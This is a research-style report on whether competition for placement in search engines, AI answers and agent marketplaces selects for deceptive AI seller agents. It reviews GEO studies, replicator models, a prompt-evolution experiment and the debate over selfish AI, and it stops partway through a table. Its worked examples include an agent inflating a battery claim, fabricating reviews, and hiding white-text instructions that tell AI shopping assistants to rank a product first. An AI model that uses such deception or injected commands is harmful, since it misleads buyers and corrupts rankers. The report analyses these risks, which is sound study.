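# Selection pressure on AI agents that compete for placement in algorithmic rankings

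## Rankings, the agents that compete in them, and the argument to be tested

A ranking orders competing items, or picks a few of them, for someone who cannot look at them all. Search engines rank web pages, social media feeds rank posts, and online shops rank products. A ranker is any system that orders or chooses among competing items, including an AI agent that compares ten offers and buys one. A ranker gives an item placement, which can be a position in a list, a citation in a written answer, or the selection itself. Publishers and sellers have worked to win placement for as long as rankings have existed. AI agents now do part of that work, and AI models make more of the choices than they used to.

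### How rankers reduce many candidates to a few

A classic search engine builds its index before anyone searches. A program called a crawler copies web pages, and the engine records which words and topics occur where. When somebody types a query, the engine pulls matching pages from the index, scores them and lists them from highest to lowest. Ideally the score would equal the chance that the page meets the person's need, but the engine cannot observe this directly, so it estimates the chance from what it can observe. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, treat the choice of estimate as the basic difference between retrieval methods. Older methods count how often the query's words occur on the page and give rare words more weight. Newer ones convert the query and the page into long lists of numbers and measure how closely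 the two lists point in the same direction.

A generative engine retrieves pages too, but it then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many of its result pages, work this way. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a custom version of Google's Gemini model writes them on top of the traditional ranking system. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, divides the process into stages. The engine first settles whether to search at all. If it searches, it retrieves a set of pages, ranks them and passes the top few to a language model, which writes the answer and attaches the citations. A page has to survive every stage, so its chance of a citation is a product:

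P(cited) = P(engine searches) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

The first factor alone can be small. Schulte and colleagues, whose audit Martinez discusses, found that ChatGPT ran no web search in 57.8% of their trials. At that rate, if a page reaches the retrieved set in one search out of ten and is cited in half of those cases, its overall chance of being cited is 0.422 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 2%.

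A social feed usually ranks posts without a query. The system gathers posts from accounts that the user follows and from strangers whose posts appealed to similar people. For each post, a statistical model estimates how likely the user is to watch it to the end, like it, comment on it or share it. The system combines these estimates into one score and shows the posts that score highest. Because the estimates come from past behaviour, a post that draws strong reactions early tends to reach more people later.

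In an agent marketplace, an AI model does the choosing. For example, a person asks for a bicycle light under $40, and a buyer agent, which chooses among offers on a user's behalf, searches catalogues or asks sellers for offers. It then reads the listings, the texts that present products, services or tools to whoever is choosing, and picks one. Stores of software tools work in much the same way. An agent with a task reads short descriptions of the available tools and calls the one that seems to fit. Second place often gets nothing in these settings, because a buyer agent that needs one light buys only one, whereas the third link on a search page still gets some visitors.

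### What placement is worth

The value of a high position is hard to measure because good items tend to rank high anyway. For about 30% of the searches in a dataset from 2012 and 2013, the travel site Expedia listed hotels in random order, which separates the effect of position from that of quality. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) used 51,510 of these randomised sessions. The average session showed about 26 hotels and led to roughly one click, and 8% of sessions ended in a booking. Moving up the list helped cheaper hotels more than expensive ones, and it tended to help appealing hotels more than unappealing ones.

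An AI summary now often takes the best position on a search page. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,065 American participants, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension deleted AI Overviews and moved the remaining results up. This raised clicks on ordinary results from 0.38 to 0.61 per search when an Overview would otherwise have appeared. Overviews therefore cut those clicks by 38%, which Agarwal (2026) revised to 39.8% in a later abstract. Most of the lost clicks would have gone to the first three results, and the effect was concentrated in searches where the Overview appeared at the top of the page.

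A citation inside the Overview brings few of the visitors back. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, examined a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an Overview. A cited publisher mostly gets a mention, which may be worth a lot to a brand but very little to a newspaper that depends on page views. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff as a result.

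### From search engine optimization to agents that sell to agents

Efforts to win placement in search have long been called search engine optimization (SEO). They range from writing clearly and making sure a site loads properly to stuffing pages with keywords and planting links. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the newer counterpart, which Aggarwal and colleagues named in a November 2023 paper. It means changing content so that generative engines or other AI systems choose or use it more often. Typical methods add quotations, statistics or references to a page, and there is good evidence that such rewriting can change how much an engine uses a page it has already retrieved.

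Language-model agents can take over this work. A language model by itself produces text in response to text. An agent runs the model in a loop, in which the model reads its instructions and the current state, chooses an action such as writing a file or calling a tool, receives the result, and repeats. A seller agent is an AI agent that writes or adapts an offer to get it chosen. It might start with a product's data sheet and an instruction to increase sales. It writes and publishes a listing, checks the listing's position and the orders that follow, reads higher-ranked listings, and rewrites its own. It can do this every hour for thousands of products. The agent's behaviour can change without retraining the underlying model, because the agent can keep lessons from earlier rounds in its notes.

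Nachimovsky and colleagues describe search as an interaction among agents that write queries, agents that write documents and agents that rank. In their experiments, a document-writing agent promoted its document more successfully when the ranker used the same language model. They also note that in earlier ranking competitions, low-ranked authors imitated whoever ranked first. Researchers have observed this "mimicking the winner" among people, among people competing with agents, and among agents alone.

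AI search is a mass product, but shopping by AI agent is tiny by comparison. Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of its search engine, has passed one billion monthly users, according to Pichai (2026), in July's *Q2 2026 earnings call*. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Stripe had handled $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier. People seem more willing to take advice from AI than to let it make the purchase. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it with the transaction. Their caution has some basis. When Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only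 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

### Goodhart's law

A ranker cannot measure quality directly, so it relies on measurable proxies for it, such as words that match the query, links, reviews, watch time, and confident descriptions. These proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

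Managers at a call centre might notice that their best staff finish the most calls per hour and start paying a bonus for finished calls. Before the bonus, a high count mostly meant that a worker solved problems quickly. Afterwards, a worker can reach the same count by hanging up on difficult callers. The count goes up, the service gets worse, and the managers can no longer use the count to tell who is good at the job.

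Search methods have long relied on the assumption that a page that uses a query's words more often is more likely to be about the query's subject. Nachimovsky and colleagues point out that this assumption weakens once authors write for rank, because they may add those words to get a better position. A page can repeat "bicycle light" thirty times and still be truthful, so the decay of a proxy and the spread of deception need separate names.

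### Inaccuracy, deception and manipulation in one listing

Suppose a seller agent has to write the listing for a bicycle light. It has the manufacturer's data sheet, which gives a battery life of six hours.

The agent writes "six hours", but the maker tested a better battery than the one it ships, and the light lasts four hours. The claim is inaccurate but not deceptive, because nothing in the agent's information contradicts it.

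Now suppose that the agent writes "ten hours", which contradicts its own information and helps the light get chosen. This report calls any claim that meets those two conditions deception. The definition makes no assumption about what the model intended, or whether a model can intend anything. A careless slip from six to ten therefore counts, while a slip from six to five does not, since it loses the seller sales. The definition misses omissions, because an agent that leaves out an unflattering fact has made no claim, even if the buyer comes away with the wrong idea.

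In a third version, the agent truthfully reports six hours, then adds a line in white text on a white background instructing any AI shopping assistant to put this light first. Every statement about the light is true, but the text is still manipulative, because manipulation means gaining placement by means other than informing the chooser, such as fabricating evidence or addressing commands to the ranking model. The two categories overlap. If the agent invents forty satisfied customers, it fabricates evidence and makes a claim that its own records contradict.

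Much optimization falls into neither category. Martinez proposes four tests of whether it is acceptable: the rewriting preserves the facts and their qualifications, a reader could verify the evidence, the text informs the user and contains no hidden instructions to the model, and it discloses its commercial purpose and treats competitors fairly. An agent that moves the battery life to the first line and links to a genuine laboratory report would normally pass.

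### The argument

When agents compete for placement, strategies that win more often tend to become more common. This effect is called selection pressure, and the worry is that it favours deception even if nobody sets out to build a deceptive agent. The argument for this has five premises.

1. Placement decides payoff. A seller whose listing the ranker passes over earns little, whatever the merits of the product.
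2. Competitors keep and copy the strategies that gain placement. An agent repeats what worked, its owner deploys more agents like it, and rivals imitate the listing at the top.
3. Rankers read proxies that a seller can produce without the quality. A sentence about a ten-hour battery does not require a ten-hour battery.
4. Faking the proxy wins more often than honest improvement does. A better battery takes months and money, and a better sentence takes seconds.
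5. Neither the models' own restraint nor the platform removes those who fake. Training against dishonesty does not hold under competition, and the operators of rankings do not catch enough offenders.

Therefore deceptive strategies spread among the agents that compete.

If agents benefit from high placement and others copy the winners, some trait will spread, but it could just as well be clearer writing or a better battery. The argument predicts deception only because it also claims that faking wins more often than real improvement does. Showing that faking sometimes works is not enough to support that claim.

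In a hypothetical market, 10% of listings exaggerate, an exaggerated listing wins twice as often as an honest one, and each strategy's share of the next round equals its share of the wins. Exaggerated listings then make up 18% of the market after one round, 31% after two and 47% after three. If the platform removed half of their wins before anyone could copy them, their advantage would disappear and their share would stay at 10%.

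## What it takes for a ranking to select among agents

In the hypothetical market of exaggerated listings, each strategy's share of the next round equalled its share of the wins. Premise 2 is that real competitors behave roughly like this, because they keep and copy whatever gains placement. High stakes alone do not guarantee this. An online shop could rank listings every hour for a year and send most of its customers to the top one, but if sellers never kept or copied what had worked in earlier hours, the ranking would not change what they write.

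### Variation, heredity and differential propagation

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: members of a population differ (variation), later members resemble the earlier ones they derive from (heredity), and some kinds leave more successors than others (differential propagation). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can hold for anything that people or programs copy, including the prompts, listings and models in a market of seller agents.

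| Population | Variation | Heredity | Differential propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, the standing instructions that agents receive | Owners instruct their agents differently | A new agent starts from an edited copy of an old prompt | Owners reuse the prompts of agents that sell |
| Listings | Sellers describe similar products in different ways | A rewrite keeps much of the old text or borrows from a rival's | Sellers imitate the listings at the top and abandon those at the bottom |
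| Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts | One model writes many different texts, and developers train several versions | A model keeps most of what it learned when its training continues | Training makes winning texts more likely, and customers move to the versions that win |

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that the heredity condition does not require reproduction, because imitation also carries information from one generation to the next. A seller who paraphrases the boldest claim in the top listing passes that claim on, even if the two listings have no sentence in common.

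The trait also has to contribute to the winning. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait must both correlate with the number of successors and help cause it. Luck can be mistaken for such a cause for a while. *DarwinX* (2026) notes that the same agent gets different results when it repeats the same tasks, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. An owner who clones this week's best seller may therefore be copying an agent that succeeded by luck.

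Chance matters most while a strategy is rare. Suppose a new deceptive trick appears in one listing and is copied 10% more often than its rivals on average. If copies arrive independently and at random, a standard result in population genetics implies that the trick has about an 18% chance of becoming established in a large market and otherwise dies out despite its advantage.

### Three routes from winning to spreading

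Winning can change a population of agents in three ways: winners are copied and losers removed, agents are trained on the outputs that won, or agents make revisions themselves. Each way requires an agent to know different things.

The owner of the agents removes and copies them. For example, someone who runs fifty seller agents with different prompts might shut down the ten with the lowest sales every month and replace them with edited copies of the best. This changes the average agent even though no individual agent changes. The agents do not need any information about the competition or each other. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a problem-solving system of this kind, in which agents that contribute to a success accumulate wealth, survive longer and more often seed new variants. In one run, agents that carried out steps or wrote final answers multiplied, while planners and literature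 searchers left few descendants. The process turned repeated successes and failures into reusable reasoning routines, so removal and copying can also spread useful behavior.

In training on winners, a developer collects the texts that won and adjusts the model's weights to make similar texts more likely, as El and Zou did with audience approval. The variants here are different outputs of one model. Again, the model needs no information about the contest, because training changes the weights whether or not the texts mention it. The change affects everyone who later uses those weights, including people who aren't selling anything.

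An agent that does its own rewriting has to see a result, such as last week's sales, and be instructed to improve it. It doesn't need to know who its rivals are, though reading their listings would help. The agents in Ying and colleagues' Bidding Arena revise their own instructions in this way. The results give an agent direct evidence of which claims work, so it could learn to make a false claim because that claim improves its results.

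*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mathematically compares how populations adapt to a changed environment under three similar processes. Under selection alone, individuals keep their behaviour, and the population adapts only as the better-suited type multiplies. The rarer that type is at the start, the longer this takes, with no upper limit, and it never happens if the type is absent. If individuals can learn and pass on what they learned, the expected time is bounded even if nobody starts with the better-suited behaviour. The population adapts even faster if its members also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best.

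The evaluator determines the direction in which agents converge, but not the speed. Lo and Zhao show that if the evaluator scores variants against the wrong target, generating more variants makes the agents converge faster on the wrong behaviour, while their measured performance keeps improving. A seller agent that tests fifty rewrites of a listing and keeps the one with the best placement is using placement as its target. The model probably overstates how quickly such an agent would converge, because in the model every variant moves at least somewhat closer to the target, whereas real rewrites often make a listing worse.

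### How fast a small advantage spreads

A simple equation called the replicator rule describes what copying does to a strategy's share of the market. Let x be the share of deceptive listings, and let w_D and w_H be the rates at which sellers copy deceptive and honest ones. The next round's share is then

x′ = x·w_D / (x·w_D + (1 − x)·w_H)

The denominator is the average copying rate, so a strategy's share grows exactly when sellers copy it at a higher rate than average. Lo and Zhao's rule for updating the shares of different types has the same form.

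If deceptive listings start at 5% of the market and sellers copy them 1.1 times as often as honest ones, the ratio of deceptive to honest listings starts at 1 to 19 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. The deceptive share is about 5.5% after one round, 12% after ten and 26% after twenty. It passes half after 31 rounds, since 1.1 to the power of 31 is slightly more than 19, and reaches 95% after another 31. Agents that revise their listings every hour would complete the first 31 rounds in a little over a day, while people who revise them monthly would take more than two and a half years.

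If an audit removes a fraction d of the deceptive listings in each round, the ratio of deceptive to honest listings grows by a factor of 1.1(1 − d). Deception stops spreading when this factor is at most 1, which requires d to be at least 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. An audit that removes 5% only slows the spread, and deceptive listings still reach half the market after 67 rounds. The threshold rises with the advantage of deceptive listings. If sellers copy them five times as often as honest ones, the audit has to remove 80% of them each round.

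When an audit mistakenly removes honest listings, it has to catch a larger share of deceptive ones to stop their spread. If it removes 5% of honest listings each round, it has to catch about 14% of the deceptive ones.

The 9% threshold assumes that deception spreads only by copying. If honest agents can also discover it through their own rewriting, an audit may contain it without eliminating it. Suppose an audit removes 15% of deceptive listings per round. With copying alone, their share would fall from 5% to below 1% in 25 rounds. But if 1% of the remaining honest listings also turn deceptive each round through their agents' own rewriting, the share settles at about 15%.

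The constant advantage of 1.1 is another simplification. The advantage could shrink as exaggeration gets more common, because buyers may become suspicious and a claim of ten hours stops standing out once every seller of bicycle lights makes it. It could also grow, for example if honest sellers go out of business or if a ranker learns to treat the inflated figures as normal.

### An experiment with arithmetic prompts

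Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested removal and copying in isolation. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their prompts, which began as reworded versions of a short instruction to act as a service that answers arithmetic problems. In each round, all 20 received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

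Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, with no charge for length. The other had no fine for wrong answers but charged one unit per output token (a word or piece of a word). An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents had no memory and got no feedback, and the researchers didn't tell them or Claude how agents earned or lost currency.

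To break even under these rules, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. The average agent started at 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer, so it would have gone bankrupt in either market after about five rounds.

The researchers ran each condition ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no payments. In the neutral condition, they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen others.

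| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The changes are visible in the text of the agents' prompts. Where mistakes were heavily penalized, the prompts came to include advice such as "Double-check your calculations." Where tokens were expensive, they came to include instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word." In eight of the ten runs of the market with expensive tokens, the entire final population descended from a single founding agent.

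Selection may not explain all of the improvement in the market that punished mistakes. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points there, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. The neutral rise was not statistically significant over ten runs (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), but Claude may tend to elaborate a prompt whenever it rewrites one, and more elaborate prompts lead to more working. Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the market that punished mistakes than in the neutral condition. The collapse to 10% is stronger evidence for selection because it went against any drift caused by the rewriting.

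Experiments on deception need the same control. If a model embellishes a little each time it rewrites a listing, exaggeration will build up in a market whether or not exaggerated listings win. Lineages can also die out by chance. Even with no selection, only about a third of the founding lineages survived 25 rounds.

Accuracy fell in the token market because it is a correlated trait, one that changes with another trait because the two share a cause. No rule rewarded wrong answers, but language models do better at arithmetic when they write out the steps, so an agent that used fewer tokens usually got fewer answers right. The correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and almost as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model rather than the market.

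The Price equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for the evolution of traits, shows why this happens. If copies resemble their originals, then

change in the average trait = covariance(copying rate, trait) / average copying rate

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and the equation has no term for why they do. A trait that accompanies success therefore spreads even if it did nothing to cause it. By Godfrey-Smith's stricter standard, the token market selected for brevity, and inaccuracy spread because it accompanied brevity.

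However, a wrong answer from an agent that writes out no working is not deception, because there is no working to contradict the answer and the error does not help the agent to be chosen. This market has no listings, no rivals to imitate and no buyers choosing among agents, and the customer pays even for wrong answers. The experiment therefore cannot show that faking beats honest improvement. Pilgrim and colleagues also used only one model and one kind of task, and they acknowledge that poor performers seem less likely to succeed where somebody checks the work.

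The experiment shows that premise 2 can hold for ordinary language models within 25 rounds, even when only edited prompts pass from one agent to the next. It also suggests how a market that rewards only persuasiveness could end up with less accurate listings. This would happen if the prompts that make a model more persuasive also make it more careless with facts. The arithmetic agents had nobody to persuade, so their results don't show whether models have that correlation.

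### Whether AI agents evolve or people breed them

Hendrycks expects selection among AI agents to go badly because he thinks that competition will make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By this he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. He thinks the three conditions for natural selection are easy to meet, because there will be many different agents, developers will build new ones from old ones, and the more successful designs will spread.

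Two of his examples apply directly to ranking. He imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and competitors will copy it. He also lists both being useful and appearing useful as traits that help an AI system spread, since an owner who cannot tell them apart will keep systems with either trait.

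In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. The traits that evolve depend on who selects and what they select for. So far, people decide which AI systems to develop and release, and Boudry and Friederich expect them to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

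Boudry and Friederich also treat natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest biological cases, small, undirected changes pass from parents to offspring and nobody plans the result, whereas AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow freely from their competitors. Nor do they think that competition has to erode safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish crashes. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources.

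Hendrycks anticipated the argument from breeding. He argues that people who select AI systems are under competitive pressure themselves, so they choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may not be what they would ideally want.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take a position between the two in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In passages that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue that easy copying by many independent users already looks more like ecology than husbandry. Even if a developer selects for docile models, downstream platforms may select for engagement, virality or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by many breeders is still breeding. If somebody breeds an AI for engagement,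 he argues, the harm comes from the human pursuit of profit, as it does when a tobacco company designs a more addictive cigarette.

Even if this reply is right, most of what premise 2 requires still holds for a ranking. A seller who clones whatever sells best is a breeder in Boudry's sense, but selects for sales and may never check whether the claims are true. The replicator rule gives the same result whether we call the process breeding or natural selection. Borrowing between competitors, which Boudry and Friederich count as a departure from typical Darwinian evolution, would make a successful trick spread faster, because unrelated sellers can copy it in a single round.

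An agent can write deceptive listings without seeking survival or power, which are the main concerns in the debate over selfish AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which sides with Boudry and Friederich, argues that selection for usefulness makes AI the opposite of dominant, and that sycophancy, or slavishly pleasing the user, is the more likely fault. Hendrycks also expects training on human approval to encourage sycophancy. An agent selected for pleasing whoever does the choosing may pose no threat to humanity but still deceive buyers, for example by claiming that a six-hour battery lasts ten hours.

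Boudry writes that a truly Darwinian account of deception would need deceptive agents to beat honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness that is heritable and advantageous in the environment where selection takes place. He thinks that current language models fail this demanding test because developers retrain models that deceive. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on how successfully it deceives anyone. That is plausible for a chatbot whose developer decides what to release next, but much less plausible for a seller agent whose owner copies the prompts with the highest sales, since a false claim that raises sales would directly increase the number of copies.

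Müller and colleagues also argue in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, so rare but catastrophic failures can go unnoticed. Boudry answers that breeders judged dogs the same way for thousands of years. But breeders lived with their dogs and could see how they behaved, while the owner of a thousand seller agents may look only at a sales chart.

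In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking each deployment for five properties: whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or other parts persist and are passed on, whether something modifies those parts, whether rewards such as engagement or market performance select among the variants, and whether the system can act on its environment. A seller agent that keeps notes, rewrites its listings and responds to sales already has most of these properties. If it can't copy itself, its owner can make up for that by cloning it manually.

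Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories and model versions. With such records, an auditor who found one deceptive listing could trace the prompt behind it and remove every listing descended from that prompt. If each discovery led to ten removals, the auditor in the replicator example would need to find only about 1% of deceptive listings per round to stop their spread.

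## What AI search engines reward

Copying spreads whatever wins placement, so the habits seller agents pick up depend on what rankers reward. For AI search, premise 1 requires that placement in an answer benefits the publisher. Premise 3 requires that rankers respond to text that a publisher can write without having anything better to offer. Both premises are convenient to test in search, because researchers can change one page, leave competing pages unchanged and repeat the question.

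### From question to citation

After a generative engine decides to search, it typically filters pages twice before writing an answer. A retriever quickly pulls perhaps a hundred passages from an index. A slower, more accurate reranker then reads each passage together with the question and keeps about ten for the language model. The publisher sees only the finished answer, so it cannot tell which stage removed a missing page.

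Suppose an engine runs a search for 60% of the questions that matter to a publisher. Its retriever finds the publisher's page in half of those searches, the reranker keeps the page in 40% of those cases, and the answer cites it in half of the cases that remain. The overall chance of a citation is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. The publisher then adds expert quotations and technical terms, and the chance that an answer cites the page after reranking rises from 50% to 60%. But the new wording matches fewer questions, so retrieval falls to 45%, and the reranker keeps the page only 34% of the time. The overall chance falls to 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.34 × 0.6, or 5.5%. An experiment that gave the page directly to the language model would show a 20% relative increase in citations, even though the page was now cited less often in the search engine.

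### Position-adjusted word count

An answer can draw on one source for a paragraph and on another for half a sentence, so a count of citations misses a good deal. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, proposed a measure that gives a source credit for the words in the sentences that cite it, with less credit for later sentences:

visibility of source c = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/N) / (total words in the answer)

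The sum runs over the sentences s that cite c. |s| is the number of words in s, pos(s) is its place in the answer, and N is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites several sources, each is credited with an equal share of its words. A final step scales the scores so that they add up to 100% across all sources.

An answer about bicycle lights might have three sentences. The first has 20 words and cites page A. The second and third have 15 words each and cite page B. Page A gets 20 × e^(−1/3) = 14.3, and page B gets 15 × e^(−2/3) + 15 × e^(−1) = 13.2. Dividing these by the answer's 50 words and scaling them to total 100% gives A 52% and B 48%, so A scores higher even though B supplied 60% of the words.

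The scores are shares, so one page can gain only if others lose. The discount for later sentences assumes that people pay less attention to them, but Martinez points out that nobody had checked this with users.

### The first GEO experiment and its 40%

Aggarwal and colleagues built a benchmark of 10,000 questions and reported results on the 1,000 they had set aside for testing. For each question, GPT-3.5 received the text of Google's top five results and wrote five answers. The researchers chose one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways.

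Without rewriting, the chosen page had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, improving fluency to 24.7% and adding references to 24.6%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7%. When the researchers added references to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1%, while the top page lost 30.3%.

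The widely repeated claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%" comes from the result for quotations, since 27.2 is about 41% more than 19.3. The figure is the increase in a page's share of an answer when the engine already has the page, not an increase in visitors. At the 1% click rate that Chapekis and colleagues found for cited sources, a thousand visits to search pages with an AI Overview bring ten clicks. If the sources split those clicks in proportion to their shares, the improved page would get 2.7 instead of 1.9.

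There is little direct evidence on traffic. Martinez describes Watanabe and Nakayashiki's study of one website, where visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after the owner optimized some of the pages. But visits to the untouched pages also grew 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT. After correcting for this growth, they estimated that optimization multiplied visits by 1.82, but a placebo test on other dates showed that this could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.16). A study at Pinterest reported 20% more traffic than in a control group, but with too little detail to support a general estimate. For publishers, premise 1 is therefore better supported as a claim about the clicks they lose to AI answers than about the clicks they gain from citations.

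The original gains also shrank when Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested the nine methods in *Beyond the Vacuum*, using two newer models to write the answers. Quotations raised the share from about 20% to 22.0% with one model and 22.6% with the other, and statistics raised it to 23.1% and 22.4%. Part of the drop may be due to slight differences in the rewriting prompts and the metric. Using the same method on every page also seems to limit the gains, since a model they trained to pick a combination of methods for each page reached 32.6% and 29.6%.

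### Rewriting in a full pipeline

*SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing stages. The researchers collected 171,003 web pages for 2,700 queries and built a small search engine to search them. A word-matching retriever selected 100 passages, a reranker kept ten, and GPT-5-mini wrote an answer with citations. For each query, the researchers picked one page from the top ten, had a model rewrite it without seeing the query, put it back in the index and ran the search again.

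They tested ten rewriting methods, including most of the original nine. When the methods changed only the body text, the results were worse on average at every stage:

| Share of target pages | Before rewriting | After rewriting the body |
|---|---|---|
| In the retriever's top 20 | 58% | 53% |
| In the reranker's top 10 | 100% | 84% |
| Cited in the answer | 50% | 47% |

The last row shows a relative fall of about 6%. AutoGEO, a rewriting system, did worst, with citations down to 39%. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) evaluated AutoGEO on both visibility and the engine's usefulness.

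Some of the damage came from word choice. One rewrite turned "eating" into "alimentary routines", a phrase that few people type into a search box. A retriever that compares meanings instead of words reduced but did not eliminate the loss at the first stage.

The table also shows the pattern from the invented example. An answer can cite only pages that reach the model. Since 84% of pages survived to that point and 47% were cited, answers cited about 56% of the survivors, up from 50%. The rewriting may have made those pages more quotable, or the survivors may have been more relevant to begin with.

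The design exaggerates the losses somewhat. Every target page started in the reranker's top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out of the top ten but could not bring one in. A page ranked fifteenth might have had more to gain.

Changing the title, summary, headings and machine-readable labels helped more than changing the body. It raised the share of pages in the retriever's top 20 to 71% and citations to 52%. Kim and colleagues then wrote a recipe with separate advice for each stage, such as putting the main claim first and naming the key entities in the title. The recipe raised citations to 58%.

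A page that only looks relevant seems more likely to pass the early stages than the late ones. In one comparison, three models rewrote the same pages. Llama 3.3 produced short texts full of keywords, which often mentioned the query's terms without answering the question. These texts achieved the best retrieval rank 42% of the time, but came first in only 13% of comparisons at the reranking stage and 7% at the citation stage.

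### Commercial engines

A homemade engine may behave differently from Google or ChatGPT. Researchers have audited commercial engines by asking them many questions and comparing the sources in their answers. Martinez reviews several of these audits from 2026. Across 4,706 queries, Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews were absent from Google's ordinary top ten for the same query, and more than a quarter were absent from the top 100.

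Grossman and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across the two lists. Two lists of ten with three sources in common have an index of 3/17, or 0.18. Across 11,500 queries, the pairwise indices for ordinary Google results, AI Overviews and Gemini were between 0.11 and 0.18. A publisher that does well in one can easily be missing from another.

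The same engine also changes its sources from one run to the next. Schulte and colleagues tracked four engines for 45 days and found that the overlap index for sources on different days was roughly 0.34 to 0.42. Sources from runs repeated within 24 hours overlapped about as little, so changes to the web explain little of the difference. Over two months, AI Overviews kept 18% of their pages, while ordinary Google results kept 45%.

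This randomness makes it harder for a seller agent to learn which rewrites work, which weakens selection for honest and dishonest tricks alike. If a rewrite raises a page's chance of a citation from 50% to 60% and the agent tries each version once, the new version will win 30% of the time, the old one will win 20% of the time, and they will tie the other half. The agent would need nearly 400 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably.

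Some pages are never considered for an answer, so their wording can't affect their placement. In Sharma's study of 112 startups, which Martinez also reviews, ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of the products when asked about them by name, but mentioned them in response to only 3.3% of the general questions for which they would have been relevant.

### Rewarded features and the cost of faking them

Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, tried to isolate what makes a model cite one source before another. The three work at Sprinklr, a software company that has internally piloted a checklist based on the study. In 252,000 trials, they gave six language models pairs of product reviews that differed in exactly one of 18 factors. They invented the brand names so that fame could not affect the results, and they swapped the order of the two reviews except when testing order itself.

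The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means the model cites the favoured version first in about 83% of trials, five times as often as the other version. Ratios in the thousands mean only that the model almost always cited one version first. The experiment did not include false versions of the reviews, so the last column below is inferred from what each change involves.

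| Favoured version | Odds ratio, lowest to highest model | What a seller would need to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| On the right topic | 221 to over 10,000 | A page that addresses the question, true or not |
| Listed first instead of second | 1,795 to over 10,000 | Success at the earlier stages |
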